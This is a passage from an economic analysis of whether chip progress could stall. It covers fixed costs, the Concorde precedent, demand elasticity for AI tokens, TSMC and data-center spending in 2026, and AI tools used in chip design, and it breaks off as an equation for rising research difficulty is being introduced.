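A long stall can make the next step more expensive. Engineers who know how to develop a new process retire or take other jobs, and a supplier that makes a part for only one kind of machine may close. Intel warned of a similar risk when it wrote that stopping after its 18A process might be irreversible.

If rebuilding teams and suppliers adds $20 billion to a $60 billion step, the wait grows by ln(80/60) / g, or about 10 years at 3% growth and 3 years at 10%. A steady loss does more harm. If the fixed cost rises by a rate d every year the industry waits, the formula becomes

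t = ln(F / V) / (g − d).

If a step costs twice its value and the market grows at 3% a year, it takes 23 years for the step to become worth its cost. A 2% yearly loss of skills extends that wait to 69 years, and a 3% loss makes it endless. In a market growing at 10%, the same 2% loss adds less than two years. Lost skills can therefore turn a stall into a plateau, but mainly in a slow-growing market.

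The chip industry would probably keep most of its skills, at least for the first ten years or so. Leading-edge fabs would stay open to produce the newest generation of chips, and chipmakers would keep replacing worn-out machines and improving yields, so toolmakers would still have customers. But the specialists and suppliers working only on the next step would be at risk. When GlobalFoundries gave up 7 nm, its competitors still had people with that knowledge, but nobody would have it if every company stopped.

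Even a successful restart would take years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, and that TSMC needs five to seven years to take a new technology from development to high volume. If the step becomes profitable in the seventh year of a stall and the industry starts work only then, buyers will get the first chips in about the thirteenth year.

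### The supersonic comparison

Supersonic passenger flight shows that a stall can last for decades. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but Britain and France gave up selling it in 1979, closed the assembly lines and destroyed the tooling. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired, although engineers know how to do it and air travel has grown greatly.

But a growing market could not have made Concorde profitable. It cost about twice as much to operate as a Boeing 747 and carried about a quarter as many passengers, so each seat cost roughly eight times as much to fly. British Airways and Air France paid much less for their aircraft than the planes had cost to build, and still lost money on them in nearly every one of the first five years. V was negative even without the cost of development. The waiting formula has no solution when V is negative, because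 a larger market multiplies the losses.

New chip generations have so far cut running costs because they use less power for the same work. Chips would resemble Concorde if a new generation cost more per calculation than the old one, counting both manufacturing and electricity, and only a few customers would pay the difference.

Regulation also kept Concorde's market small, whereas no comparable law forbids finer transistors. The United States has banned civilian supersonic flights over land since 1973, so Concorde flew mainly over the Atlantic. *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights* (Novak, 2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration proposed lifting the ban in June 2026. The proposal includes noise standards for the new aircraft, according to *'Lightning speed'* (Revell, 2026).

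The long stall in supersonic airliners also lasted because ordinary airliners kept improving, a cause that applies more directly to chips. In the 1990s NASA was working with manufacturers on technology for a new supersonic airliner. According to Air & Space's *Why We Don't Have an SST*, Boeing then concluded that such an aircraft would have to be as quiet and economical as the best existing subsonic one, which was impossible, and NASA ended the programme because it had no industry partner left. A postponed chip generation would also face stronger competition every year, because manufacturers would finish paying off their existing fabs and could sell the older chips more cheaply.

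Governments didn't end the stall either. Britain and France paid for Concorde largely for prestige and to support their aircraft industries, but no government has since paid to bring a successor into service. NASA still does supersonic research, and *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight* (Ryan, 2026) reports that its quiet X-59 aircraft reached Mach 1.1 in June 2026. Public research can preserve skills for decades without producing anything customers can buy.

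Private companies are now trying to restart supersonic travel. Aerion, which planned a business jet, collapsed in 2021 for lack of money. That left Boom Supersonic, which had just announced a highly conditional agreement to sell United Airlines 15 aircraft, with options on 35 more, as Leeham News' *10 Minutes About SSTs* (2021) reported. Boom's XB-1 test aircraft has since become the first independently developed jet to break the sound barrier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

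Boom Supersonic expects the stall to end soon. In *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the company argues that the technology and the business case are now both in place, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. In November 2026 it fired the core of its new engine for the first time. Boom intends the core for power generation as well as for aircraft, according to Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. If the power business succeeds, it will pay part of the fixed cost, leaving less for airlines to cover.

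The history of supersonic flight shows that a growing market doesn't always end a stall. But it is a poor guide to how likely a stall in chips is, because supersonic flight faced high running costs and a legal ban that chipmakers don't.

### A permanent floor under the cost of computing

Long-range forecasts of computing power often leave out fixed costs and markets. The forecaster fits a curve to past performance per dollar, and the choice of curve largely determines whether the forecast shows a plateau.

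*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) shows how much this matters. The model estimates when a project could run a detailed simulation of a human brain. It generates 100,000 possible futures, randomly choosing for each one the computing power required, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and the dates of the necessary advances in brain scanning and neuroscience.

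To model hardware progress, Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to random samples of historical data. An appendix instead uses an exponential curve, which grows at a constant rate forever.

| Hardware curve | Median arrival date, if it arrives | Futures in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling, data from Koh and Magee | 2064 | 20% |
| Levelling, data from Nordhaus | 2059 | 51% |
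| Exponential | 2115 | None |

The exponential curve gives a later date than the levelling curve, even though it is more optimistic about the long run. It follows the average pace over the whole record, which was slower than the pace after 2000. The levelling curve reflects the recent speed-up, so it climbs faster at first, but in many futures it levels off too low.

Past data provide very little information about where growth would level off, because an S-curve looks almost exponential until it starts to bend. Sandberg's 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 runs from about 10^9 to 10^46 million instructions per second. The top of that range exceeds a physical limit that Sandberg cites for computation by a kilogram of matter. The 20% and 51% therefore don't estimate the chance of an economic plateau. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% as a serious bound, and wrote that a minimum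 economic cost per operation is "not obviously true", since a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources.

The economist Robin Hanson had objected to the floor in an earlier version of the model, which used the Nordhaus data. He accepted that physical quantities have limits and that costs might fall more slowly. But he found it very implausible that the cost of artificial computing would soon stop falling permanently while still far above the brain's, since the brain is a biological device that seems far from optimal. He also pointed out that the model never lets the project's budget grow, which amounts to assuming that economic growth ends.

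Hanson's point about the budget is strong. If the cost of computing reaches a floor that leaves the hardware ten times too expensive, then by the waiting formula a budget that grows by 3% a year covers it after 77 years, so the floor delays the project but doesn't rule it out. The comparison with the brain is weaker evidence. It shows that physics permits cheaper computing, but a manufacturer would still have to find a way to build it at a profit. Hanson was arguing against a permanent floor, so an economic plateau of 30 or 40 years is compatible with everything he said.

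### If AI spending stops growing after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) was part of a forum exchange about what would happen to computing power if AI companies could no longer increase their spending. Nesov wrote that the computing power of the clusters that train the largest AI models was on course to grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending. A cluster cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 to $28 billion in 2026. On the same trend it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

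Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. If spending then stopped rising, further growth would come only from price-performance, which improves about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Even this pessimistic case assumes that hardware keeps improving at its usual rate for those 22 years.

One reader questioned that assumption. Better hardware seems to need ever more research, which chip sales pay for. If spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would too, and the gains might drop to almost nothing. Nesov agreed that this would make the slowdown worse, but regarded 1.4 as a starting point because the trend had continued through many changes in what drove it. Nesov also doubted that spending would stay completely flat, since more people would still be adopting AI. The reader conceded that mobile phone sales might keep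 transistor research growing.

Another participant tried to derive the 1.4 from its components for the period to 2045. They expected computing power per area of silicon to grow by a factor of 1.25 a year, mostly through denser transistors. The area a dollar buys would grow by a factor of 1.1 a year, through cheaper manufacturing and a one-time fourfold gain as Nvidia's profit margin shrank. Nesov replied that this margin made up only about a quarter of the cost of a data center. Eliminating it would give a one-time gain of 1.33 times, less than a year of progress at the usual rate, so the forecast relied too heavily on the shrinking margin.

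The two nevertheless reached similar overall growth rates. Nesov allowed for investment growing 1.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, which multiply to about 1.55. The other participant got nearly the same result from 1.3 for chip production and 1.2 for efficiency. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. However, Nesov expected "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

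If the number of researchers stayed constant, progress would slow steadily for decades without stopping, so the worry that gains would almost vanish looks exaggerated. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the industry had to double its research effort for every five doublings of chip density. Without that growth in effort, the pace would halve over every five doublings. Starting from one doubling every two years, the first five would take about 14 years instead of 10, and the next five about 28.

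This calculation is too optimistic in two ways. A constant budget pays for fewer researchers as wages rise, and research is only part of the fixed cost, which also includes fabs and machines. A chipmaker can cut its research staff by a tenth and finish a little later, but it needs all of the fabs and machines to produce a new generation of chips. If flat sales no longer cover them, it can't put the finished research into production until they do.

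## How demand for computing pays for the next step

Better chips create part of their own market, because people find new uses for computing when it gets cheaper, and their spending helps pay for the next generation. This demand feedback has financed the chip industry for sixty years, and in 2026 much of the money comes from AI. It counts against premise 2 of the plateau argument, that what buyers will pay for a new generation cannot keep rising as fast as its fixed cost.

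### How one generation finances the next

A new generation of chips makes computing cheaper or faster, so some tasks that used to cost too much become worth doing. Chip sales rise, and chipmakers spend part of the profit on research, tools and factories for the next generation.

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) traced this loop from early computers, which only the military, the space programme and a few other customers could justify buying, to a market of more than two billion personal computers. PC sales grew about 9% a year from 2000 to 2010. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new fabs between 2008 and 2017.

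The next big use of computing power is hard to foresee, even for chip designers. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built special chips for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Hooker (2020) explains in *The Hardware Lottery* that these chips soon disappeared because they had no consumer market to pay for repeated redesigns. Meanwhile, demand for video games paid for the development of graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Researchers started using GPUs for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, Google needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

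Gamers paid for hardware that later made a much larger market possible. A forecaster in 2000 who counted only existing uses of computing would have missed that market.

### When a lower price raises spending

Cheaper computing raises the industry's revenue only if buyers purchase enough extra computing power to outweigh the lower price. TrendMacro (2002) told investors that Moore's law gave chipmakers "an incurable addiction to growth". If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, customers have to double the amount they buy every 18 months just to keep revenue the same.

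Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant and the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, then

quantity is multiplied by p^(−ε), and total spending by p^(1−ε).

When the price halves, spending rises by 41% if ε is 1.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and falls by 29% if ε is 0.5. Demand is called elastic when ε is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

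Both cases turned up in the AI market in the summer of 2026. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. At the end of July OpenAI lowered the price of its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by 20%, and that of the smaller Luna by about 80%, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was selling both at a further 50% off. Terra therefore cost 60% less than before for most of a 19-day promotion, and its daily use rose 5.6-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Spending on Terra changed by a factor of about

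5.6 × 0.4 = 2.24,

which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.9.

That figure is weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. About three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's competitors, who may have sold less computing as a result. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the promotion began. After it ended, their price on OpenRouter doubled, yet over the next six days customers used them 38% more than during the promotion. A higher price can't explain that increase, so some of the earlier growth must have had other causes, such as customers discovering a new product.

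The inelastic example comes from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that between the start of August and early September the average price businesses paid per token fell by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. In August the top 1% of spenders, who provide about 80% of the two companies' business revenue, cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10%. If these customers' price fell by 30%, they bought

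0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29

times as many tokens for less money, an elasticity of about 0.7. This estimate is rough too, because the average price fell partly because customers had switched to simpler models.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to measure the response more carefully by comparing day-to-day price changes among companies that sell access to the same AI model. They found elasticities just above 1. Customers can easily switch between sellers of the same model, so demand in the whole market probably responds less. They concluded that in the short run, lower prices are unlikely to raise total use enough to produce a Jevons paradox. The term refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

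Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the paradox is already happening. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But the models had also become much more capable, so customers might have spent more even if prices had not fallen. Demirer and colleagues noticed that although models of a given quality had become far cheaper, the average price paid per token had stayed about the same, because buyers kept moving to better models.

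Demand should respond more strongly to falling prices over decades, because people have time to invent new uses for computing. Since 1986, chip sales have grown about fifteenfold as a share of world output, while transistors have become far cheaper. This fits elastic demand in the long run, although nobody can cleanly separate the effect of price from that of new inventions.

### How elastic demand has to be

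The next generation needs more than constant revenue, because it costs more than the last one. Suppose each generation lets a dollar buy m times as much computing and has c times the fixed cost of its predecessor. If chipmakers earn a constant share of what customers spend, the feedback alone pays for the next generation when m^(ε−1) is at least c, or

ε ≥ 1 + ln(c) / ln(m).

Bajarin's estimates for fab capacity imply that c is about 1.35. If computing per dollar doubles with each generation, ε has to be at least 1.43. The minimum rises to 1.74 if the gain is only 1.5-fold, and to about 2.6 if it is 1.2-fold. Shrinking gains therefore weaken the feedback even if customers' response to price stays the same.

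Demand also grows for other reasons, such as rising incomes and better software. If these add 7% a year, and generations come three years apart and double computing per dollar, an elasticity of about 1.14 is enough. The short-run estimates for tokens are close to this threshold, so we can't tell from them whether the feedback is strong enough.

Token prices are also an imperfect guide to chip demand. They can fall because an AI company accepts less profit or uses more efficient algorithms. In either case, chipmakers gain only if customers use so many more tokens that serving them takes more chips.

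### The loop in reverse

The loop can also slow progress. If chips improve more slowly, customers have less reason to replace the ones they own, so sales fall and less money goes into developing the next generation.

In a footnote about software bloat, Sandberg and Bostrom described how a slowdown in hardware progress could reinforce itself. New programs tend to need more computing power than old ones for the same task, partly because programmers save effort by writing less efficient code. Rapid hardware progress makes this waste less noticeable, but the waste also gives users a reason to buy new hardware. If progress slowed, programmers would have to write leaner code, and old machines would stay usable for longer. They thought this could severely reduce the growth of computing power.

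Suppose PC owners buy a new machine when it is four times as fast as their old one. If speed doubles every two years, they buy every four years. If it doubles every three years, they wait six, and yearly sales to the same number of owners fall by a third.

Customers did start waiting longer to replace their devices. Thompson and Spanuth's 2021 article, an expanded version of their brief with the same title, cites Intel's chief executive as saying that people used to replace their PCs every four years but now did so every five or six. American smartphone owners upgraded every 23 months on average in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018. If the number of owners stayed constant, the longer wait would reduce phone sales by 26%. Slower hardware progress is a likely cause, but neither figure measures how much of the change came from leaner software.

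A slowdown of this kind doesn't have to end in a halt. Suppose progress slows by 10%, and the lost sales slow it by another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on. These losses total about 17%, and the industry settles at a slower pace. Progress would stop only if each round of losses were as large as the one before.

The PC example, where sales fall in proportion to the pace of progress, could come close to that. If research budgets then fell in proportion to sales, and the pace of progress fell in proportion to research, as in Bloom and colleagues' measure of research productivity, each round would repeat the full loss. In practice, people also replace broken machines and new users keep entering the market, so the losses should shrink from round to round.

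Software bloat matters less to demand from data centers, which now buy so many chips. A cloud company pays for the electricity that wasted operations use, so it already has a reason to use efficient code. It also buys new chips to get more work out of a limited power supply, and would still have reason to do so if its software stopped growing.

### Thompson and Spanuth's fragmenting cycle

Thompson and Spanuth saw a different threat. For decades almost everyone used general-purpose CPUs, which can run any program, so each buyer helped pay for improvements that benefited all the others. They argued that users were now switching to specialised processors, which do fewer things but do them much better, leaving fewer buyers to pay for better CPUs.

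In one model, a user can spend the same money on one specialised chip now or on a series of steadily improving CPUs. If the specialised chip is ten times as fast, the CPUs catch up in about six years when they improve by 48% a year, but need 30 years when they improve by 8% a year. These rates come from US price statistics, which show processor performance per dollar growing by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013.

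A specialised chip also has its own design cost, so it pays only if users need enough of them. The slowdown in CPUs reduced that number sharply:

| Speed compared with a CPU | Chips needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed when CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 100 times | about 83,000 | 15,000 |

Once some users switch to specialised chips, CPU makers have less money for improvements, so CPU progress slows further and specialised chips become attractive to still more users. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a fast lane, for users with enough demand to justify their own chips, and a slow lane for everyone else.

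According to the article, the fixed cost of a leading-edge fab, including process development, rose by 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, while the chip market grew by only 5% a year from 1996 to 2016. The remaining manufacturers could afford this because so many others dropped out. By the article's count, the number with a leading-edge fab fell from 25 to 4, so the average remaining manufacturer's share of the market grew by about 14% a year.

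That can't continue after only one company is left. The paper calculated that, if the trends went on, the industry would be down to one company sometime between 2026 and 2032, and a new fab for each generation would then cost as much per year as the whole industry earned. It presented this as proof that the trends had to break, and predicted that manufacturers would dramatically slow the release of new generations within about ten years.

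### What AI chips did to the prediction

Thompson and Spanuth were right that users would move to specialised chips. They named deep learning as a fast-lane application and counted GPUs as specialised processors. They also foresaw that cloud companies could pay for such chips and rent them out to customers too small to order their own.

But funding for new generations of chips continued. If chip sales had kept growing at 5% a year from $343 billion in 2016, they would have reached about $560 billion in 2026. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) expects 2026 sales of $1.8 trillion, and even without memory chips the total would be close to $800 billion. Three companies are still competing to make chips at 2 nm.

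A foundry can use the same research and many of the same machines to make a CPU and an AI processor. A customer who switches from one to the other still helps pay for the next process generation, and contributes more if they buy larger chips or more of them. The fragmenting cycle therefore threatens CPU design teams more than it threatens chip manufacturing.

Thompson and Spanuth wrote in a footnote that specialisation might hurt manufacturing anyway, because they expected specialised chips to use older processes and their owners to replace them less often. AI chips partly fit the first expectation, because Nvidia made its Blackwell processors on a 5 nm-class process when Apple's phone chips had moved to 3 nm. But AI customers have since become a major reason for TSMC to build more 3 nm fabs, and they are helping to fill its 2 nm lines. The second expectation is hard to test because most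 AI chips in use are only a few years old.

AI has even brought buyers back to general-purpose processors (CPUs). TSMC's Wei told investors in October that AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other programs, were increasing demand for CPUs, according to 张. The same demand helped Intel decide to go ahead with its 14A manufacturing process.

Consumer products and other price-sensitive markets are in the slow lane, and Wei said they were suffering from more expensive components. TSMC's revenue from digital consumer electronics fell by 12% in the third quarter, while its revenue from high-performance computing rose by 22%. So far, AI has split users as predicted, but it has increased funding instead of reducing it. That increase depends on one group of customers, and the predicted loss of funding could still happen if they left.

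### TSMC's money in 2026

TSMC can currently pay for its expansion out of its own earnings. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, about 50% higher than a year earlier in Taiwan dollars (Business Standard, *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast*, 2026). After production, research and other running costs, 58.7% of that revenue, or about $27 billion, remained as operating profit. At that rate, TSMC earns the hypothetical generation's $60 billion fixed cost in a little over half a year.

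The company spent $13.8 billion on plants and equipment in the quarter, slightly less than half of the cash its business brought in. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities. It expects revenue of $52.3 to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter and growth of about 44% for the whole year.

TSMC plans capital spending of $60 to $64 billion for 2026 and has not given a figure for 2027. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, 张 reports. Part of this money adds 2 nm and 3 nm capacity rather than funding future generations, but the spending does show that TSMC trusts its sales forecasts. The company also benefits because customers have few alternatives. According to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), it was becoming more open about its bargaining power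 over customers.

### The customers' customers

Most of the money behind AI chips comes from a few technology companies that build data centers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the four largest companies' spending plans for 2026 and got $720 to $740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in their January plans. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

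These companies have begun to spend more than they take in. Meta, for example, generated $32.8 billion in cash in the third quarter and invested $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion. The table combines Fitzgerald's list with the cash flows 张 reported.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
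|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Together the four companies had a free cash flow shortfall of about $26 billion in three months, though they don't all calculate free cash flow the same way. Some of the shortfall had other causes. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up stocks of its own AI chips, which it has begun to sell.

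Alphabet's cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time on record, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs* (2026). Meta followed in October, and investors seemed to be growing wary of the spending on data centers, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). A week later Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day, their largest drop since the company went public. The rating agency S&P expects a group of six companies, which also includes Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

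### How much the next generation depends on AI

TSMC earned 68% of its third-quarter revenue from high-performance computing and 21% from smartphones. Its total revenue rose by $6.5 billion from the second quarter, and high-performance computing accounted for about $5.7 billion of that increase. High-performance computing also includes ordinary server and PC processors and network chips, so AI's share of revenue is lower than 68%, but AI drives most of the growth.

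The hypothetical generation illustrates the possible effect of losing this business. The foundry spends $60 billion, including $10 billion on research, and sells 1.2 million wafers a year for five years. Suppose AI customers were expected to buy 60% of those wafers but bought none.

| Case | Extra margin needed per wafer |
|---|---|
| AI customers buy as planned | $13,200 |
| They disappear after the fab is built | $33,000 |
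| The foundry expects no AI orders and builds a smaller fab | $16,500 |

A foundry that anticipates the loss needs to earn only a quarter more from each wafer, and smartphones and other products might cover that. TSMC introduced its 5 nm and 3 nm generations before the AI boom, when phone makers were its most important early customers.

But the customers who remained might also pay less, because a power saving is worth less to a phone maker than to an AI company whose data center is short of electricity. AI revenue therefore matters most for generations that offer small gains at a high price, as A14 and its successors are likely to do.

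### Lasting demand or a bubble

The optimists can point to growing demand for cloud computing. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud, compared with a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion and Google's made $11.1 billion. Microsoft had $677 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill, 73% more than a year before. It lowered its spending plan for 2026 only because other companies delivered data center capacity late. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would not have enough capacity even after spending $220 billion (cited in Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*).

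TSMC has more reason than most to doubt such statements, since it would be left with empty fabs if they proved wrong, but Wei said that its checks on American data centers and their power supply had gone well. TSMC can use these checks to confirm that the chips will go into working data centers, but not that the owners will earn back what they paid.

Pessimists focus on that second step. Ramp's figures show the heaviest business users trying to control costs. Between early August and September, the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%, and Ramp's economist said that some companies now steer employees to cheaper models by default. He called the falling price of tokens "a crack in the AI thesis", though not the end of the boom. According to Roytburg, Morgan Stanley warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be at risk if token prices don't hold up, because the borrowers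 had started building data centers before they had tenants.

Large order books don't fully answer this, because a contract is worth only as much as the customer's ability to pay. Negative cash flow doesn't prove a bubble either, since a data center costs money at the start and earns it back over years. The cloud results are better evidence about total demand than Ramp's figures, which cover only one payment company's clients and came out seven weeks earlier. The cloud results make it unlikely that the boom depends on chips that sit idle, but they are weaker evidence that revenue will justify another large increase in spending. Some in the industry expect spending to reach $1.3 trillion in 2027.

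Demand could also last without growing. If AI stayed useful but customers stopped increasing their budgets, chip sales would level off and the waits between generations of chips would get longer.

### What a collapse would do

If investors stopped financing data centers, data center owners would order fewer chips, and chip designers would order fewer wafers. The price of AI processors would probably fall too, but Nvidia's large profit margin would absorb much of the drop before foundries had to lower their prices. Foundries would be hurt mainly by selling fewer wafers.

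A14 would probably survive, because TSMC plans trial production in 2027 and has already done most of the research. TSMC might build fewer fabs, though. Intel's 14A would be in more danger because Intel's foundry business is still losing money.

TSMC would face a harder decision over the first generation after the A14 family, because it would have idle 2 nm and 3 nm fabs and could offer those wafers cheaply. The smaller fab planned without AI orders needs an extra $16,500 per wafer. If the remaining customers would pay only $10,000 extra, the step would cost about 1.65 times its value. By the waiting formula, it would become worthwhile after about 7 years if the market grew by 7% a year, or 17 years if it grew by 3%.

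A crash can also help start the next expansion. New owners would buy the bankrupt data centers and could rent out computing far below its original cost, and some of the uses this made possible might later grow into paying markets. After the dot-com boom ended, worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and took until 2004 to recover. Intel still introduced 130 nm products in 2002 and 65 nm products, two generations later, in 2006.

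That precedent is only partly reassuring, because fabs then cost about $2 billion and many more companies competed at the leading edge. After a crash today, the few remaining manufacturers could all decide to wait at the same time. But the wait would last for decades only if the market also grew slowly after the crash, with no new use of computing taking over from AI as AI took over from smartphones.

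## How better computers make the next step cheaper

An unprofitable chip generation can become profitable without any growth in sales if its fixed cost falls. Computers help lower that cost because engineers use them to design chips, develop manufacturing processes and run fabs, so better chips make the research for the next generation easier. This research feedback counts against premise 4 of the plateau argument, that an unprofitable step stays unprofitable for decades. But each step is also harder than the one before, so the fixed cost falls only if the feedback lowers it by more than the added difficulty raises it.

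### Computers at work in chipmaking

To design a chip, engineers write code that describes what each part should do in every clock cycle. Software translates the code into logic gates, places the gates on the chip, draws the wires between them and simulates the result to find mistakes. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, traced automatic layout to the 1980s, when Mead and Conway put chip design on a regular grid that algorithms could fill in. He also mentioned a newer optimisation method that cut the power use of Intel chips by 30%. But every new generation of chips changes the physics of the circuits and needs new design software, so part of the work on that software goes into keeping up with those changes.

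A new process also needs a new library of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2022 that redrawing the company's library used to take about ten people most of a year, but that a program running on a couple of GPUs could do 92% of the cells in a few days.

Process engineers simulate transistors before they make them. Some programs calculate how current flows through a proposed shape, and others calculate how the atoms of a new material share electrons. The standard method for simulating atoms needs about eight times as much computing for twice as many atoms, so a computer twice as fast can handle only 26% more atoms. Researchers can simulate larger samples by training neural networks on these calculations and using them to estimate the forces between atoms.

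Computers also prepare the masks. The classical limit on how small a spot light can focus to is about 193 / 2.8 = 69 nm for the 193 nm light in older lithography machines. Markov explained that chipmakers got past this limit partly by computing how the light would blur a pattern, then shifting the edges of the mask's shapes until the blurred image came out right. The corrected mask may look quite unlike the circuit it prints.

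Nvidia, which sells software for computing chip mask patterns and the GPUs that run it, said in 2024 that one set of masks could take 30 million hours of processor time. In its tests with TSMC, GPUs did the work 45 to 60 times as fast. On 40,000 ordinary processors the job would take a month. A 45-fold speed-up would cut that to about 17 hours, so engineers could correct a mask and try again the next day. The speed-up saves little money by comparison, because at an assumed 3 cents per processor hour the whole job costs $900,000, which is small next to the fixed cost of a chip generation.

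In the fab, software compares measurements from each wafer with the target and adjusts the machines, and image-recognition programs look for defects. If such methods raise the yield from 60% to 66%, the fab produces 10% more working chips from the same wafers and equipment.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

The best-known claim about AI in chip design comes from a 2021 *Nature* paper by a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie. Their program placed a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, one at a time, and learned from a score that combined wire length with how crowded the layout was. The team reported that the program took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months.

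Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and commercial software usually did better. Markov, by then at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, also attacked Google's results. Google replied that Kahng's group had skipped the program's training on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum, in 2024.

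Google says it has used the program for three successive AI chips, with wires 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. Google has little reason to use a bad tool on its own chips, so the program is probably useful. But these figures compare it only with people, so they don't show whether it beats the best alternative. That dispute matters little for the research feedback, because the older techniques that Kahng's group preferred also run on computers and improve with more computing power.

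### Agents that design chips

Newer systems use language models as agents that write code, run tests and revise their work. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaEvolve had proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming AI chip, and that the chip's designers had adopted the change.

A start-up called Verkor went much further in March 2026. Its agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compares this with the 18 to 36 months a commercial chip takes, but commercial chips are far more complex, so the comparison exaggerates the agent's advantage. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the processor was roughly equal to a cheap Intel chip from 2011, and Verkor tested it in simulation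 without manufacturing it.

The agent also depended on people who knew what to ask for. *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, a forum post, quotes Verkor's finding that the specification had to be tight and measurable. The agent sometimes designed a significantly slower processor when it had no target for the number of clock cycles per instruction. Once it had one, it measured its design and kept working until it met the target.

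*Beacon* (2026), a paper on agents that choose the main hardware settings of AI chips, notes that most chip-design agents get their feedback from compilers, simulators, rule checkers or people. The first three are computer programs, so a faster machine lets an agent make more attempts. For a comparably simple design, Tom's Hardware puts the total at "many tens of billions of tokens". At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, 30 billion tokens would cost $30,000, far less than a team of engineers.

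The agents' results depend heavily on how people use them. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents start in a more abstract programming language and refine the detailed hardware code afterwards. Across 11 tasks, the resulting circuits ran on average 2.6 times as fast as circuits that agents wrote directly in hardware code. The test used chips that a user can rewire after manufacture, and it didn't compare either method with the work of experienced engineers. Dally still described designing a whole GPU from a prompt as a distant goal.

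Cheaper design would help small customers most. If agents halved the extra $300 million that a new design cost in the earlier example, a company that needs 300,000 wafers would save $500 per wafer, while one that needs 10,000 would save $15,000 per wafer. Some companies that now stay on older processes could then afford the newest one, and the foundry could spread its fixed cost over more wafers.

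### An equation for the growing difficulty

Individual tools can't show whether the feedback is strong enough. For that, economists use an equation with two opposing forces:

growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the quality of the hardware, such as transistor density or computing power per dollar.
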